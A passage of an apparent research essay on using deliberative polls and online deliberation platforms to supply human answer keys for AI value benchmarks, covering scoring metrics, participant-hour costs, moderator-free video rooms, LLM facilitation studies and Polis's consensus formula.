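# Scaling Public Deliberation to Thousands of Value Questions for AI Benchmarks

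## Why deliberation yields tens of verdicts and benchmarks need thousands

A value benchmark is a set of questions or scenarios that researchers put to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out what it treats as right, fair or acceptable. Each question or scenario is called an item. Some benchmarks take their expected answers from moral theory, such as utilitarianism or a philosopher's list of common moral rules. Others take them from crowds of people, including users of online forums, as *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes in a short survey of the field. When people supply the answers, the score measures how far the model agrees with them, so it depends a good deal on who those people were and how much thought they gave the questions.

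Deliberation is one way to get more thoughtful answers. People meet and weigh reasons for and against a proposal before giving their own judgment. Political scientists have organised such meetings for decades, and some AI researchers now want to use the results as a standard for language models. But a benchmark can hold thousands of items, and a deliberating group gets through only a few issues in a weekend.

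### How a model gets its score

The simplest scoring rule compares two percentages. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The human reference for each dilemma is the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable. The researchers then put the dilemma to a model as many times as there were commenters, and took the absolute difference:

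Δ = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model runs answering "acceptable" |

If 60% of people and 85% of the model's runs accept the behaviour, Δ is 0.25. This was also the average gap for the best single models in the study, all since superseded. On dilemmas that split the commenters almost evenly, those models still tended to settle on one answer, and the gap rose to about 0.34.

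With more than two answer options the comparison needs a distance between distributions. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, read off the probability a model gives to each option of a survey question, for example 70, 20, 8 and 2%, and set it against the answers of national samples in twelve Asian countries and territories. Suppose the people in one such sample had split 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Call the model's distribution P, the people's Q, and the midpoint between them M. The Jensen-Shannon distance is then

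√( ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M) )

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it comes to 0.28. An influential early benchmark, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), subtracted the distance from 1 to get a similarity, in this case 0.72. The formula ignores the order of the options, so that "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as from "strongly disagree". For ordered scales *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which one would have to move answers along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.58 of a step.

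All of these formulas take the human data as given, but that data is often limited. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which asks models to rate the moral acceptability of scenarios paired with images, uses the mean of three annotators' ratings as its target. Russo and colleagues had an average of 32 forum comments per dilemma, from people who had chosen to comment. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's dataset of contested prompts, which drew on a much broader group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. However, each person ranked and rated answers alone.

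### Considered answers and their critics

Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* bases its case against first answers on "rational ignorance": one person's opinion has so little effect on public policy that people have little reason to study the question or face its trade-offs. Ordinary polls therefore record impressions of headlines. When people get information and a reason to use it, their answers can change a lot. In a 2011 event on Korean unification, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% before deliberation to 78% after. In London in 2010, support for making officials disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. The university chose which results to show and includes no control group beside them, so some of the change may have other causes. Still, a shift of 35 points is larger than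 the average gap between the best models and the Reddit commenters. A model that matched the Korean participants perfectly before deliberation would have scored Δ = 0.35 afterward if its answers had stayed the same.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, add an argument from legitimacy. People who disagree about abortion or taxes may still agree on a fair procedure for forming opinions, even though they will never agree on which answers a model should give or in which direction it should nudge its users. Such a procedure would bring a random sample of people, including opponents, into the same room with balanced information and enough time. If participants change their minds, they do so mainly for reasons they accept. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a related recommendation based on survey data. Nearly everyone says they want truthful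 AI, but people have quite different ideas of what makes something true, so the paper suggests asking about specific values with the trade-offs in view.

The strength of this argument depends on the benchmark item. Stanford recommends its method for issues on which the public knows little or has not faced the trade-offs. Energy policy fits that description, but many benchmark items, such as a quarrel between siblings over a wedding invitation, fit it less well because the forum's readers already have most of the relevant facts.

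The main objection is that deliberating about an answer does not make it correct. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says that human preferences are evidence relevant to alignment, the effort to make AI act on human intentions and values, "but they are not its final standard". A model that resists a widespread prejudice will score badly if the answer key comes from a public that holds it. Stanford's own list of results includes a hard case from Sofia, where Bulgarians spent a weekend in 2007 deliberating about policy toward the Roma minority. Agreement that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, but agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone rose from 60% to 69%. A benchmark builder who used the survey taken after deliberation as the answer key would reward a model for moving away from segregation and also for moving toward a stereotype.

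A considered answer is also not automatically representative. Organisers select participants by lottery, but people can decline, and DemocracyNext, an organisation that advises governments on citizens' assemblies, lists young people, rural residents and people of lower socio-economic status among those who accept less often. Organisers correct for this with demographic quotas. In an evaluation for the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė call the lottery "not a statistically perfect method" and report the argument that a group can match the census on age and income and still miss part of the range of opinion. For that reason, Climate Assembly UK also balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change. Quotas can't correct for the effect of deliberation itself, which makes participants differ from a public that hasn't deliberated.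 Their answers estimate what the public would think under good conditions, so a model whose answers match theirs may not match what most people think now.

Defenders can concede nearly all of this. Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not train models toward agreement with deliberative polls, and that some other process might improve people's beliefs more. Defenders can still claim that, on questions where information and opposing arguments matter, the answers of a few hundred people who have encountered both are better evidence than three ratings or a few dozen comments. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) warns that a majority label can hide the minority view, so it helps to keep the whole distribution of answers. Below, a "deliberated verdict" on an item therefore means the distribution of participants' private answers after deliberation, with no claim that the most common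 answer is right.

### What a deliberating group does with its time

Mini-publics are groups chosen largely by lot to resemble a population and asked to deliberate on its behalf. Two formats matter most here.

A citizens' assembly begins when a public authority sets a question and promises to respond to the outcome. Organisers send invitations to between 2,000 and 30,000 people chosen at random, then hold a second lottery among those who volunteer, with quotas for gender, age, place and social background. To study the issue, members receive a kit of perhaps 50 to 200 pages and question experts and advocates, and they can ask for more speakers. They then weigh the options in small groups and in plenary, with trained facilitators, and draft recommendations, which they vote on at the end. A common rule of thumb is that about 80% of members should be able to live with a recommendation, and a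 minority report may include proposals that fell short.

All this takes a long time. According to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, the six assemblies in an OECD database averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings, spread over about eleven months. At eight hours a day, an average assembly takes roughly 13,500 participant-hours (one participant-hour is one person deliberating for one hour). The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, with 100 citizen members, considered five issues: abortion, ageing, referendums, fixed-term parliaments and climate change. DemocracyNext advises at least four full days, or about 40 hours, for even a modest question.

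A deliberative poll is shorter and more like an experiment. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample on the issue, then invite its members to a weekend of discussion and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators and agree on questions for a panel of competing experts. They hear the answers in a session with all the groups, then take the original survey again. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus on the issue. The polls in Česnulaitytė's data, all commissioned by public authorities, averaged 226 people and 1.6 days.

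A deliberative poll suits a benchmark better than an assembly does. An assembly produces a negotiated text, which may contain compromises that no member would have written alone, and there is no obvious way to compute Δ against a text. A deliberative poll records every participant's private answers to fixed questions before and after deliberation. It also covers more per hour, though how much more depends on what one counts.

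### Agenda items, survey questions and benchmark items

Three units are easy to confuse. An agenda item is a proposal that a room discusses. A room is one small group with one agenda at one time. A survey question is something participants answer privately before and after the discussion. A benchmark item is something a model answers. One discussion can serve several survey questions, and one survey question can serve several benchmark items.

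A 2009 deliberative poll in Porto Alegre, Brazil, shows the first of these steps. Participants discussed career reform in the civil service, and the survey asked what pay increases should be based on. Support for years in service fell from 66% to 49%. Support for evaluations by coworkers, by subordinates and by the employees themselves fell by 20 points in each case, while support for productivity rose from 69% to 71%. One theme therefore gave five usable results, but the survey had to ask about each one, because nobody could have worked out the figure for productivity from the figure for years in service. Each extra question takes a participant well under a minute.

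The second step is riskier. A benchmark writer might turn the seniority question into a scenario in which a city manager asks a chatbot whether to promote the longest-serving clerk or the most productive one. The Brazilians' verdict on the principle is relevant, but they never considered this case, so the writer has assumed how their verdict applies to it.

Deliberation and benchmarks also call for different kinds of questions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a practitioners' checklist under which an issue that needs only a yes or a no is unsuitable for public deliberation, because a good question leaves room for trade-offs. Benchmark items, however, tend to be yes-or-no questions. Deliberative polls get around this by having people discuss a proposal and the arguments about it, then answer closed questions about it, and a deliberated benchmark would have to do the same.

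DeliberationBench shows how many proposals existing polls can supply for a benchmark. To compare how chatbots and deliberation shift people's opinions, Hewitt and colleagues used four of the largest American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023. The polls covered tax and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and the behaviour of AI chatbots. They had 2,460 participants in total and yielded 65 proposals in 12 topics. Small groups discussed the proposals by topic, a handful at a time.

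That number is small compared with the size of benchmarks built without deliberation. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 114,745 pairs of prompts, each pair arguing opposite sides of a controversy. The main test in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios from the VALDI benchmark. X-Value, the benchmark in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), covers 14 languages, with five to seven issue categories per language and 50 items per category, for a total of between 3,500 and 4,900 items.

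| Benchmark | Items | Human answers behind each item |
|---|---|---|
| VAL-Bench (Gupta and colleagues) | 114,745 prompt pairs | None: the score compares a model's two answers with each other |
| VALDI (*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*) | 4,941 scenarios | None: the score compares a model's stated values with its actions |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset (Russo and colleagues) | 1,618 dilemmas | About 32 forum comments |
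| CoVal (Hitzig and colleagues) | 986 prompts | About 17 people, rating alone |
| DeliberationBench (Hewitt and colleagues) | 65 proposals | 393 to 962 people, after deliberation |

In this small selection, the two benchmarks that use no human answers are the largest, and the one built on deliberation is by far the smallest. VAL-Bench could become so large because a language model extracted its prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies and no human had to answer them. It rewards a model for holding the same position under opposite framings, whatever the position is, so a consistently repugnant model could do well. A few thousand items is a more reasonable target for deliberation than VAL-Bench's 114,745 pairs, but even that is remote. At the rate of 65 proposals from four polls, 5,000 items would take more than 300 polls, and the Stanford lab has run a little over 150 in its history.

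### Five thousand items in hours

Suppose, then, a benchmark of 5,000 items, about the size of VALDI, whose builders want a deliberated verdict on every one. Ten rooms of ten people discuss each item for fifteen minutes. The total is a product of four numbers:

hours = items × rooms per item × people per room × hours per discussion

One item takes 10 × 10 × ¼ = 25 participant-hours, and 5,000 items take 125,000. If each participant gives five hours, which is enough for twenty items, the builders need 25,000 people.

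These inputs resemble current practice. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs video discussions without a human moderator. Each discussion usually lasts an hour and covers three to six agenda items, which leaves ten to twenty minutes per item, minus the time for introductions. Ten rooms produce 100 answers per item. On an evenly split question, a random sample of 100 estimates the share in favour to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The true margin is wider because people in the same room have heard the same arguments, so their answers are not independent.

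The same chapter catalogues all 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants that the platform hosted up to December 2025, on subjects from the Chilean constitution to plastic use in Japan. About 30,600 people spent a total of 61,316 hours in rooms. (Dividing those hours by the scheduled room-hours gives ten people per room, as in the example.) The benchmark's 125,000 hours would be about twice what one of the busiest platforms in the field hosted in these events over nearly six years, and each person would deliberate for five hours, compared with an average of two on the platform. The largest event, a 2022 deliberation on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, brought together 7,863 people in 32 countries for a total of 19,060 hours, and the benchmark would need between six and seven events of that size.

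The figure covers only time in rooms. It leaves out the surveys, reading, expert panels, recruitment and preparation. For ordinary mini-publics, organisers spent twelve weeks or more preparing for the first meeting in half of the cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data. The Stanford platform also shows participants arguments that organisers have vetted in advance for each agenda item. Somebody would have to write and check 5,000 such sets, and an error or slant in one set would reach all ten rooms.

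With a single room per item, the total falls to 12,500 hours, or 2,500 people giving five hours each. That is less than the average citizens' assembly uses, and about two thirds of what the metaverse event used. But only ten people now decide each item, so the margin of error on an evenly split question grows to about 31 percentage points either way, wider than most of the differences between models that a benchmark is supposed to detect. Worse, if eight of the ten end up in favour, nobody can tell whether the proposal or one fluent participant persuaded them.

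The equation shows where else savings could come from. Replacing moderators with software, or video with text, would lower the price of each hour without changing the number of hours. Shortening discussions would reduce the last factor, but at some point they would stop being deliberation. Using fewer people per item would reduce the middle two factors. It would also reduce precision, as just described, although answers pooled over many items may support conclusions about a model that no single item could. Deliberating on fewer items would reduce the first factor. If each discussed proposal informed five benchmark items, 1,000 proposals would be enough, and there may be little reason to discuss items people already agree on. These savings multiply. Discussing 1,000 proposals in three rooms each, for ten minutes per proposal, would take 5,000 participant-hours, about a quarter of what the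 metaverse event used.

Researchers could instead have groups deliberate on a sample of items, fit a statistical or language model to the results, and use it to predict the remaining verdicts. Deliberation hours would then not have to grow in proportion to the benchmark, but most of the answer key would be verdicts that no group had reached.

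## How a video discussion runs without a human moderator

Even a benchmark built partly on prediction needs data from real discussions. With a human moderator in every room, the full plan of 5,000 items would take 12,500 hours of moderation, or more than 1,500 eight-hour days. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, looked up 316 American facilitators on a booking site and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. Volunteers would cost less, but organisers would have to find and train them, and a moderator's own beliefs can influence a discussion. *Reason against the machine?* (2022), a review of online deliberation for large crowds, raises both problems and cites an estimate of one moderator for every 20 users.

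The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions without a human moderator in the room. Software manages the speaking queue and the timing, participants decide when they have finished with a topic, and a small staff watches many rooms at once. The platform is meant to let an unlimited number of people deliberate in small groups at the same time, according to *Online Deliberation Platform* by Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy.

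### One session from arrival to survey

Participants sign in on a web page shortly before the start. Organisers used to assign people to rooms in advance, but they couldn't predict who would turn up, so the rooms came out uneven. Now the software waits until enough people have arrived, draws at random from those waiting, and fills one room to its ideal size before opening the next. Latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms, which matters when comparing rooms because punctual and late people may differ in other ways. Since January 2026 the platform has logged the method used for each assignment, which analysts can check.

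Participants first receive instructions, sometimes after a welcome video. They then take turns introducing themselves, which also lets them practise asking to speak. A recorded voice then presents the first agenda item. The vetted arguments for and against the proposal appear beside the video.

One person speaks at a time, and everyone else's microphone stays off. To speak, participants click a button to join a queue that the whole room can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default, and anyone with more to say goes to the back of the queue. A second button lets a participant interrupt by talking over the speaker for 15 seconds while the speaker's timer pauses. The participant must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. According to Gelauff and colleagues, people mostly interrupt to report sound problems or ask for an urgent clarification.

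Under these rules, the fifteen minutes in the running example allow twenty full turns, or two for each of ten people. A participant could give a reason in the first turn and answer an objection in the second, but could speak a third time only if others took short turns.

When nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the software sends everyone a written encouragement, called a nudge. It also nudges anyone who has been silent for a set time, typically 180 seconds. If ten people take full turns, only four or five can speak in any three minutes, so the individual nudge works more like a routine reminder than a response to unusual quiet. Some nudges include the argument on the agenda that the room has discussed least and invite the person to comment on it. The software skips some nudges at random so that the designers can measure the effect of the rest. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept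 all nudges off participants' screens, although the logs recorded them as shown. Researchers who use data from that period have to treat the nudges as missing.

After the last item, organisers can add a 15-minute phase in which the group drafts questions for a panel of experts. Each participant proposes one question. The group ranks the proposals, improves them in order of rank, and then selects two in separate votes, which helps it avoid sending two versions of the same question. The panel session and the second survey then follow, as in any deliberative poll.

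A benchmark builder has to write that survey and the agenda together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three events on the platform, could match only eight survey questions from one event directly to agenda items. The other two events had long surveys, but their questions did not match the transcripts cleanly. Unmatched questions still record how opinions changed, but nobody can trace the change to what participants in a room said about the item.

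### How the software divides the time

Every room has to finish on schedule, especially if a panel is waiting. Organisers give each agenda item a duration, which the software treats as a proportion. At the start of each item it calculates

time for this item = (time left − 15 minutes for drafting questions) × this item's duration ÷ total duration of the items still to come, including this one

Suppose an hour-long session has three items with planned durations of 10, 10 and 20 minutes, and the introductions end after 9 minutes. Setting aside 15 of the remaining 51 minutes for drafting leaves 36 for discussion, so the first item gets 36 × 10/40 = 9 minutes. At any time, participants can call a private poll on whether to move on. It passes if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, vote in favour. At 90% of the allotted time (8 minutes and 6 seconds) and again at 100%,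 the software prompts participants to say whether the group has covered all the arguments. At 120% (10 minutes and 48 seconds), it automatically moves the group to the next item. People already in the queue may still speak, but nobody else can join it.

The remaining items absorb whatever time the first one saved or overspent:

| When the room leaves the first item | Time allotted to the second | Time then left for the third, if the second runs exactly to time |
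|---|---|---|
| After 6 minutes, by vote | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After 9 minutes, by vote | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| After 10.8 minutes, by force | 8.4 minutes | 16.8 minutes |

The table ignores the time it takes to empty the queue. The last item gets no extra 20%, because the session has to end, so every earlier overrun shortens its time. If four items of equal weight share 60 minutes and the room uses the extra 20% on each of the first three, they get 18, 16.8, 15.1 and 10.1 minutes. A benchmark builder who wanted comparable verdicts would have to vary the order of items among the ten rooms, or the last item would regularly get the least thorough discussion.

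Each session also has a fixed overhead, including about five minutes of recorded instructions. If introductions take another five, a one-hour session without a drafting phase has 50 minutes for discussion, enough for three fifteen-minute items. A drafting phase reduces this to 35 minutes, enough for two. Most items on the platform's usual agenda of three to six an hour therefore get less than fifteen minutes. Counting whole sessions, the running example grows from 125,000 participant-hours to about 167,000 at three items an hour and 250,000 at two. Longer sessions would spread the overhead over more items, if people stayed for them.

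### What the software decides and what people decide

The platform uses AI to transcribe speech as people talk, estimate how toxic and how relevant each contribution is, and track the arguments a room has neglected. When the discussions end, the AI groups the participants' questions for the experts and, within minutes, proposes a short list that represents the different groups. Organisers can keep the participants' own wording or have the AI write one question for each group.

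The software cannot punish anyone. If a contribution gets a high toxicity score or contains a banned term, the software polls the other people in the room about it and sends the case and the poll result to human supervisors. The same happens when one participant reports another as abusive or off-topic. A supervisor can then message the person, temporarily stop them from speaking, or remove them. Supervisors can also enter a room unseen, move the discussion forward, or return it to an earlier phase. A separate helpdesk handles broken microphones and lost connections.

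Gelauff and colleagues want a human to approve most AI interventions in live discussion because a conversation can't be rerun. They are more comfortable with using AI to prepare and analyze an event because people can check its work before it affects anyone.

### Why the platform has no moderator persona

The designers chose not to give the software a name, voice or face, partly because human moderators have a limited role in deliberative polling. Under the guidelines, moderators should not share their opinions, add outside information, correct false statements, take a show of hands or push for consensus, and they should intervene as little as possible. Most of what remains is procedure, which a queue and a timer can handle in full view of everyone. The designers also want participants to talk to each other and take responsibility for the conversation, and they expect that participants would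 defer to a persona. For the same reason, the software never summarises the discussion, which would require selecting some points and dropping others.

This restraint seems to do little harm to the discussion as a whole. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, judged a Japanese event on the platform to be on a par with an earlier in-person event on a similar topic. But the platform does not flag made-up statistics or prompt participants to give reasons for their conclusions, both of which language models could do. When someone makes up a statistic, the other participants can rely only on the vetted arguments, their own knowledge and perhaps a later panel.

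### Language models that join the conversation

The best recent result for active facilitation comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three did a hiring exercise by text chat. Each member had some information about the candidates that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. After new messages, one model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score passed a threshold, a model wrote that intervention without access to the right answer. All three members chose correctly in 33% of the groups without facilitation and in 57% of those with it.

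Alsobay and colleagues had found no such improvement in a larger experiment with 281 groups of five. Their facilitator, an older model, wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Groups shared more information but did not make significantly better decisions, and human facilitators without professional training did not help significantly either. The tasks may explain part of the difference in results. In the earlier study everyone's initial information favoured the same wrong option, whereas in the hiring exercise members started out favouring different candidates, so groups had no shared mistake to overcome.

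Both tasks had a correct answer, which contested benchmark items lack. Facilitation in the hiring exercise also raised the number of messages expressing agreement by nearly 60% and more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. Agreement was desirable there because participants earned a bonus for agreeing on the right candidate. In a deliberated verdict, though, the spread of opinion is part of the result, and a facilitator that moved people toward agreement would make the public look more united than it is.

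An experiment by Google DeepMind is closer to a value question. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real money among charities after five minutes of text chat. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred having a facilitator to talking without one. Facilitation also changed where some of the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator questioned people's reasoning and 3.8 points less when it mainly summarised. The transcripts suggest this happened because the models kept repeating the splits people had proposed, which gave unusual proposals extra weight. The summarising model also wrote 186 words a round, more than the 128 written by the three people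 combined.

The researchers treat the steering result as exploratory, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. Still, an effect of this kind would be worse for a benchmark than its size suggests. The sampling error of 100 answers is larger, at about 10 points, but it varies randomly from item to item, so averaging over many items reduces it. If one model facilitates every room, its biases may push related items in the same direction, and adding rooms won't correct that. Human moderators have biases too, but hundreds of moderators are unlikely to share all of them.

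Small changes to a facilitator can also matter. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports two live studies that used the same model but gave the facilitator different playbooks, or written guidance on how to act. Participants in the second study rated the facilitator about a quarter of a standard deviation less productive. They also started with a slightly less favourable view of AI, which may account for some of the drop.

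Most of this evidence comes from text chat among three to five strangers, while a Stanford room holds about ten people on video. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) argues that people can easily ignore a written intervention, but that a spoken one carries more authority and makes them more likely to defer to the system's framing. A spoken facilitator might therefore keep better order than a written one, but also steer the discussion more.

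In April 2026, researchers at the University of Turku in Finland ran a randomised experiment in which 470 students in 86 small groups spent about two hours on Zoom writing recommendations about AI in university studies. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes four conditions, which vary whether AI helps participants learn about the topic and whether it helps them combine their views. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026), contains the recommendations and very favourable ratings from participants, but leaves the main results, on the effects of AI, to a publication that has not yet appeared. Every group had a trained human facilitator, so the results will be about AI as an assistant and won't show whether it can replace a moderator.

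AI can also help before a discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel 2026), some participants first thought through their views with a chatbot that was instructed not to direct them. Across 391 groups, their later discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality than those of people who had not reflected first, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected on their own. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. For a benchmark, this looks safer than live facilitation because the model is not involved while participants are influencing one another. The chatbot could still shift opinions in the private conversation, so builders would need to survey participants before and after it.

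### Filling and watching the rooms

Software can run any number of rooms, but each one still needs ten people present at the same time. Organisers can spread the ten rooms for a benchmark item over different days and time zones, unless the rooms share an expert panel. The 2022 metaverse event had 890 rooms in four sessions, or about 220 per session. At three items an hour, the running example would need about 75 sessions of that size.

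Many of the people who sign up would miss part of the discussion. Participants in the metaverse event spent an average of 2.4 of the 5 scheduled hours in rooms. In an October 2025 event for 3,028 Americans, the average was 49 minutes of a single session of about 70 minutes. Both averages cover only people whom the platform assigned to at least one room, so they leave out those who never appeared. Gelauff and colleagues suggest this happens because an online event is easy to join and therefore easy to skip. If the benchmark's participants also stayed for 2.4 of 5 hours, the original 125,000 hours would require about 52,000 people instead of 25,000. The Turku organisers had better attendance with one two-hour meeting and a payment of €80, but only 470 of the 591 students they selected took part.

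Staffing is a smaller constraint. Gelauff and colleagues describe a typical team as a few administrators, a few helpers and one or more people on the helpdesk. Their work grows with the number of rooms. If one room in twenty needed attention during an hour, 220 rooms would produce eleven cases, some at the same time. Supervisors also have to understand what participants are saying, and the metaverse event ran in 19 languages.

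### Who writes the briefings

A platform without a moderator depends heavily on its briefing material. Participants learn what the issue is about from the arguments on the screen and have to rely on them because nobody corrects mistakes. The platform also takes the text of many nudges from these arguments. Preparing them takes the same work whether one room or a hundred will discuss an item. With three arguments on each side, 5,000 items would require 30,000 arguments. If three items share an agenda, there would also be nearly 1,700 agendas, each needing its own expert panel if the builders wanted panels. They would probably have to drop the panels, and participants would lose their best chance to have a factual mistake corrected.

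AI can do much of the writing. Gelauff and colleagues propose that it draft agendas for human experts to vet. If two reviewers with opposing views each spent half an hour on every draft, the whole benchmark would need 5,000 hours of review. That is about two and a half years of work for one person, but a small amount compared with the participants' 125,000 hours. It would be harder to find reviewers who know enough about thousands of subjects to notice what a draft leaves out.

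There is reason to expect that a model listing arguments for and against a proposal will omit some. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models as summarisers of public deliberations and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that models trained to summarise from news articles and government reports may favour people who write in that style. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites evidence of political bias in open-source models and warns that politicians who draft with AI could import views their party rejects. None of these papers measures slant in lists of arguments, where the model is explicitly told to cover both sides. But a reviewer would find a missing argument harder to spot than a badly worded one, which is at least on the page.

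The platform would make such an omission worse because its nudges direct people to neglected arguments on the list. Participants would hear repeatedly about the views the drafting model had included, but the missing ones would come up only if someone thought of them. The benchmark could also become circular. If the drafting model belongs to the same family as a model being tested, people will have deliberated using that family's framing of the issue, and the tested model's score may rise for that reason alone.

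In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a paper on urban planning, experts prepare a briefing that everyone reads, and a language model then helps each person question and explore it. Everyone starts from the same information, but the experts have to do all the writing. For 5,000 items, it seems more practical to have AI models from several developers draft the arguments, have people with opposing views review them, and ask participants to add any that are missing.

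Builders could also measure the slant by taking a sample of items and, for each one, giving five rooms a briefing written by people and five rooms a briefing drafted by AI. With 50 people on each side, the difference on a single item would have a margin of error of about 20 points, which is too wide to be useful. Over 200 items, the margin on the average difference would fall to about 1.4 points, without accounting for people in the same room influencing each other. Before the comparison, builders would have to record which answer the suspected slant would favour on each item, because shifts in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out.

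## How text platforms gather and merge opinions

Unlike a video room, which needs ten people online at the same time, many text platforms let people read what earlier participants wrote, respond and leave. This removes the speaking queue and most of the scheduling. Software then combines the responses. The result may be a share of votes, a paragraph that a language model writes for the group, or a change in people's answers to a fixed question, though only some of these can serve as a deliberated verdict.

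### Polis: voting on short statements

Polis, which dates from 2012, is open-source software for consulting large groups. The organiser asks a question and supplies some initial statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply to it. They can also write their own statements, up to 140 characters long, for others to vote on. In some conversations, a moderator has to approve these first.

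The best-known use of Polis came in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the software's developers, reports that close to 2,000 people took part and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. Some disagreements were also about wording. Opponents of Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve.

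To find such points of agreement, Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Here is an invented example, far smaller than any real conversation:

| Participant | 1. Allow the app | 2. Require insurance | 3. Publish fares in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 |
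| C | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| E | −1 | +1 | not seen |
| F | −1 | 0 | not seen |

E and F left before statement 3 came up. Polis fills their empty cells with the average of the other votes in the column, here +1. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, and uses the top two as the axes of a map. In this example, the horizontal axis is the vote on allowing the app and the vertical axis is the vote on insurance. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes toward the centre of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(all statements ÷ statements the person voted on), which is about 1.22 for E and F. It then uses k-means clustering to sort people into groups of near neighbours, trying two to five groups and keeping the number that separates people most clearly.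 With two groups, A to D are in one and E and F are in the other.

The software then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates:

P(group, statement) = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

group-informed consensus = P(group 1, statement) × P(group 2, statement) × …

| Statement | Votes in favour | P for A–D | P for E–F | Consensus |
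|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow the app | 4 of 6 | 5/6 | 1/4 | 0.21 |
| 2. Require insurance | 4 of 6 | 4/6 | 2/4 | 0.33 |
| 3. Publish fares in advance | 4 of 4 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 0.42 |

Statements 1 and 2 have equal support overall, but statement 2 scores higher because its support comes from both groups. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the formula is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority, so even a small group can keep a statement from scoring well by uniting against it. Statement 3 shows a weakness in the formula. It ranks first even though nobody in the second group has seen it, because the added 1 and 2 set that group's estimate to ½.

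In the median Polis dataset in one public collection, participants had filled only 15.5% of the cells, according to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026). To test the effect of missing votes, the researchers took complete ballots from two French elections in which voters could approve several candidates, deleted some of the votes and recalculated the ranking. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show and kept few votes, the ranking correlated negatively with the one from the full data. Even with every vote present, the formula placed the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12 in 2007, although 47% of these voters approved of him. Instead of dividing participants into groups once, Blair and colleagues propose checking a statement's support among both those who agree and those who disagree with each of the other statements. In their tests, this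 gave much steadier rankings.

The groups are also hard to check. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes, because Polis starts each update from the previous result. Recalculating from the final votes gave the same number of groups as Polis in only 70 of 112 conversations.

### Vote shares as verdicts

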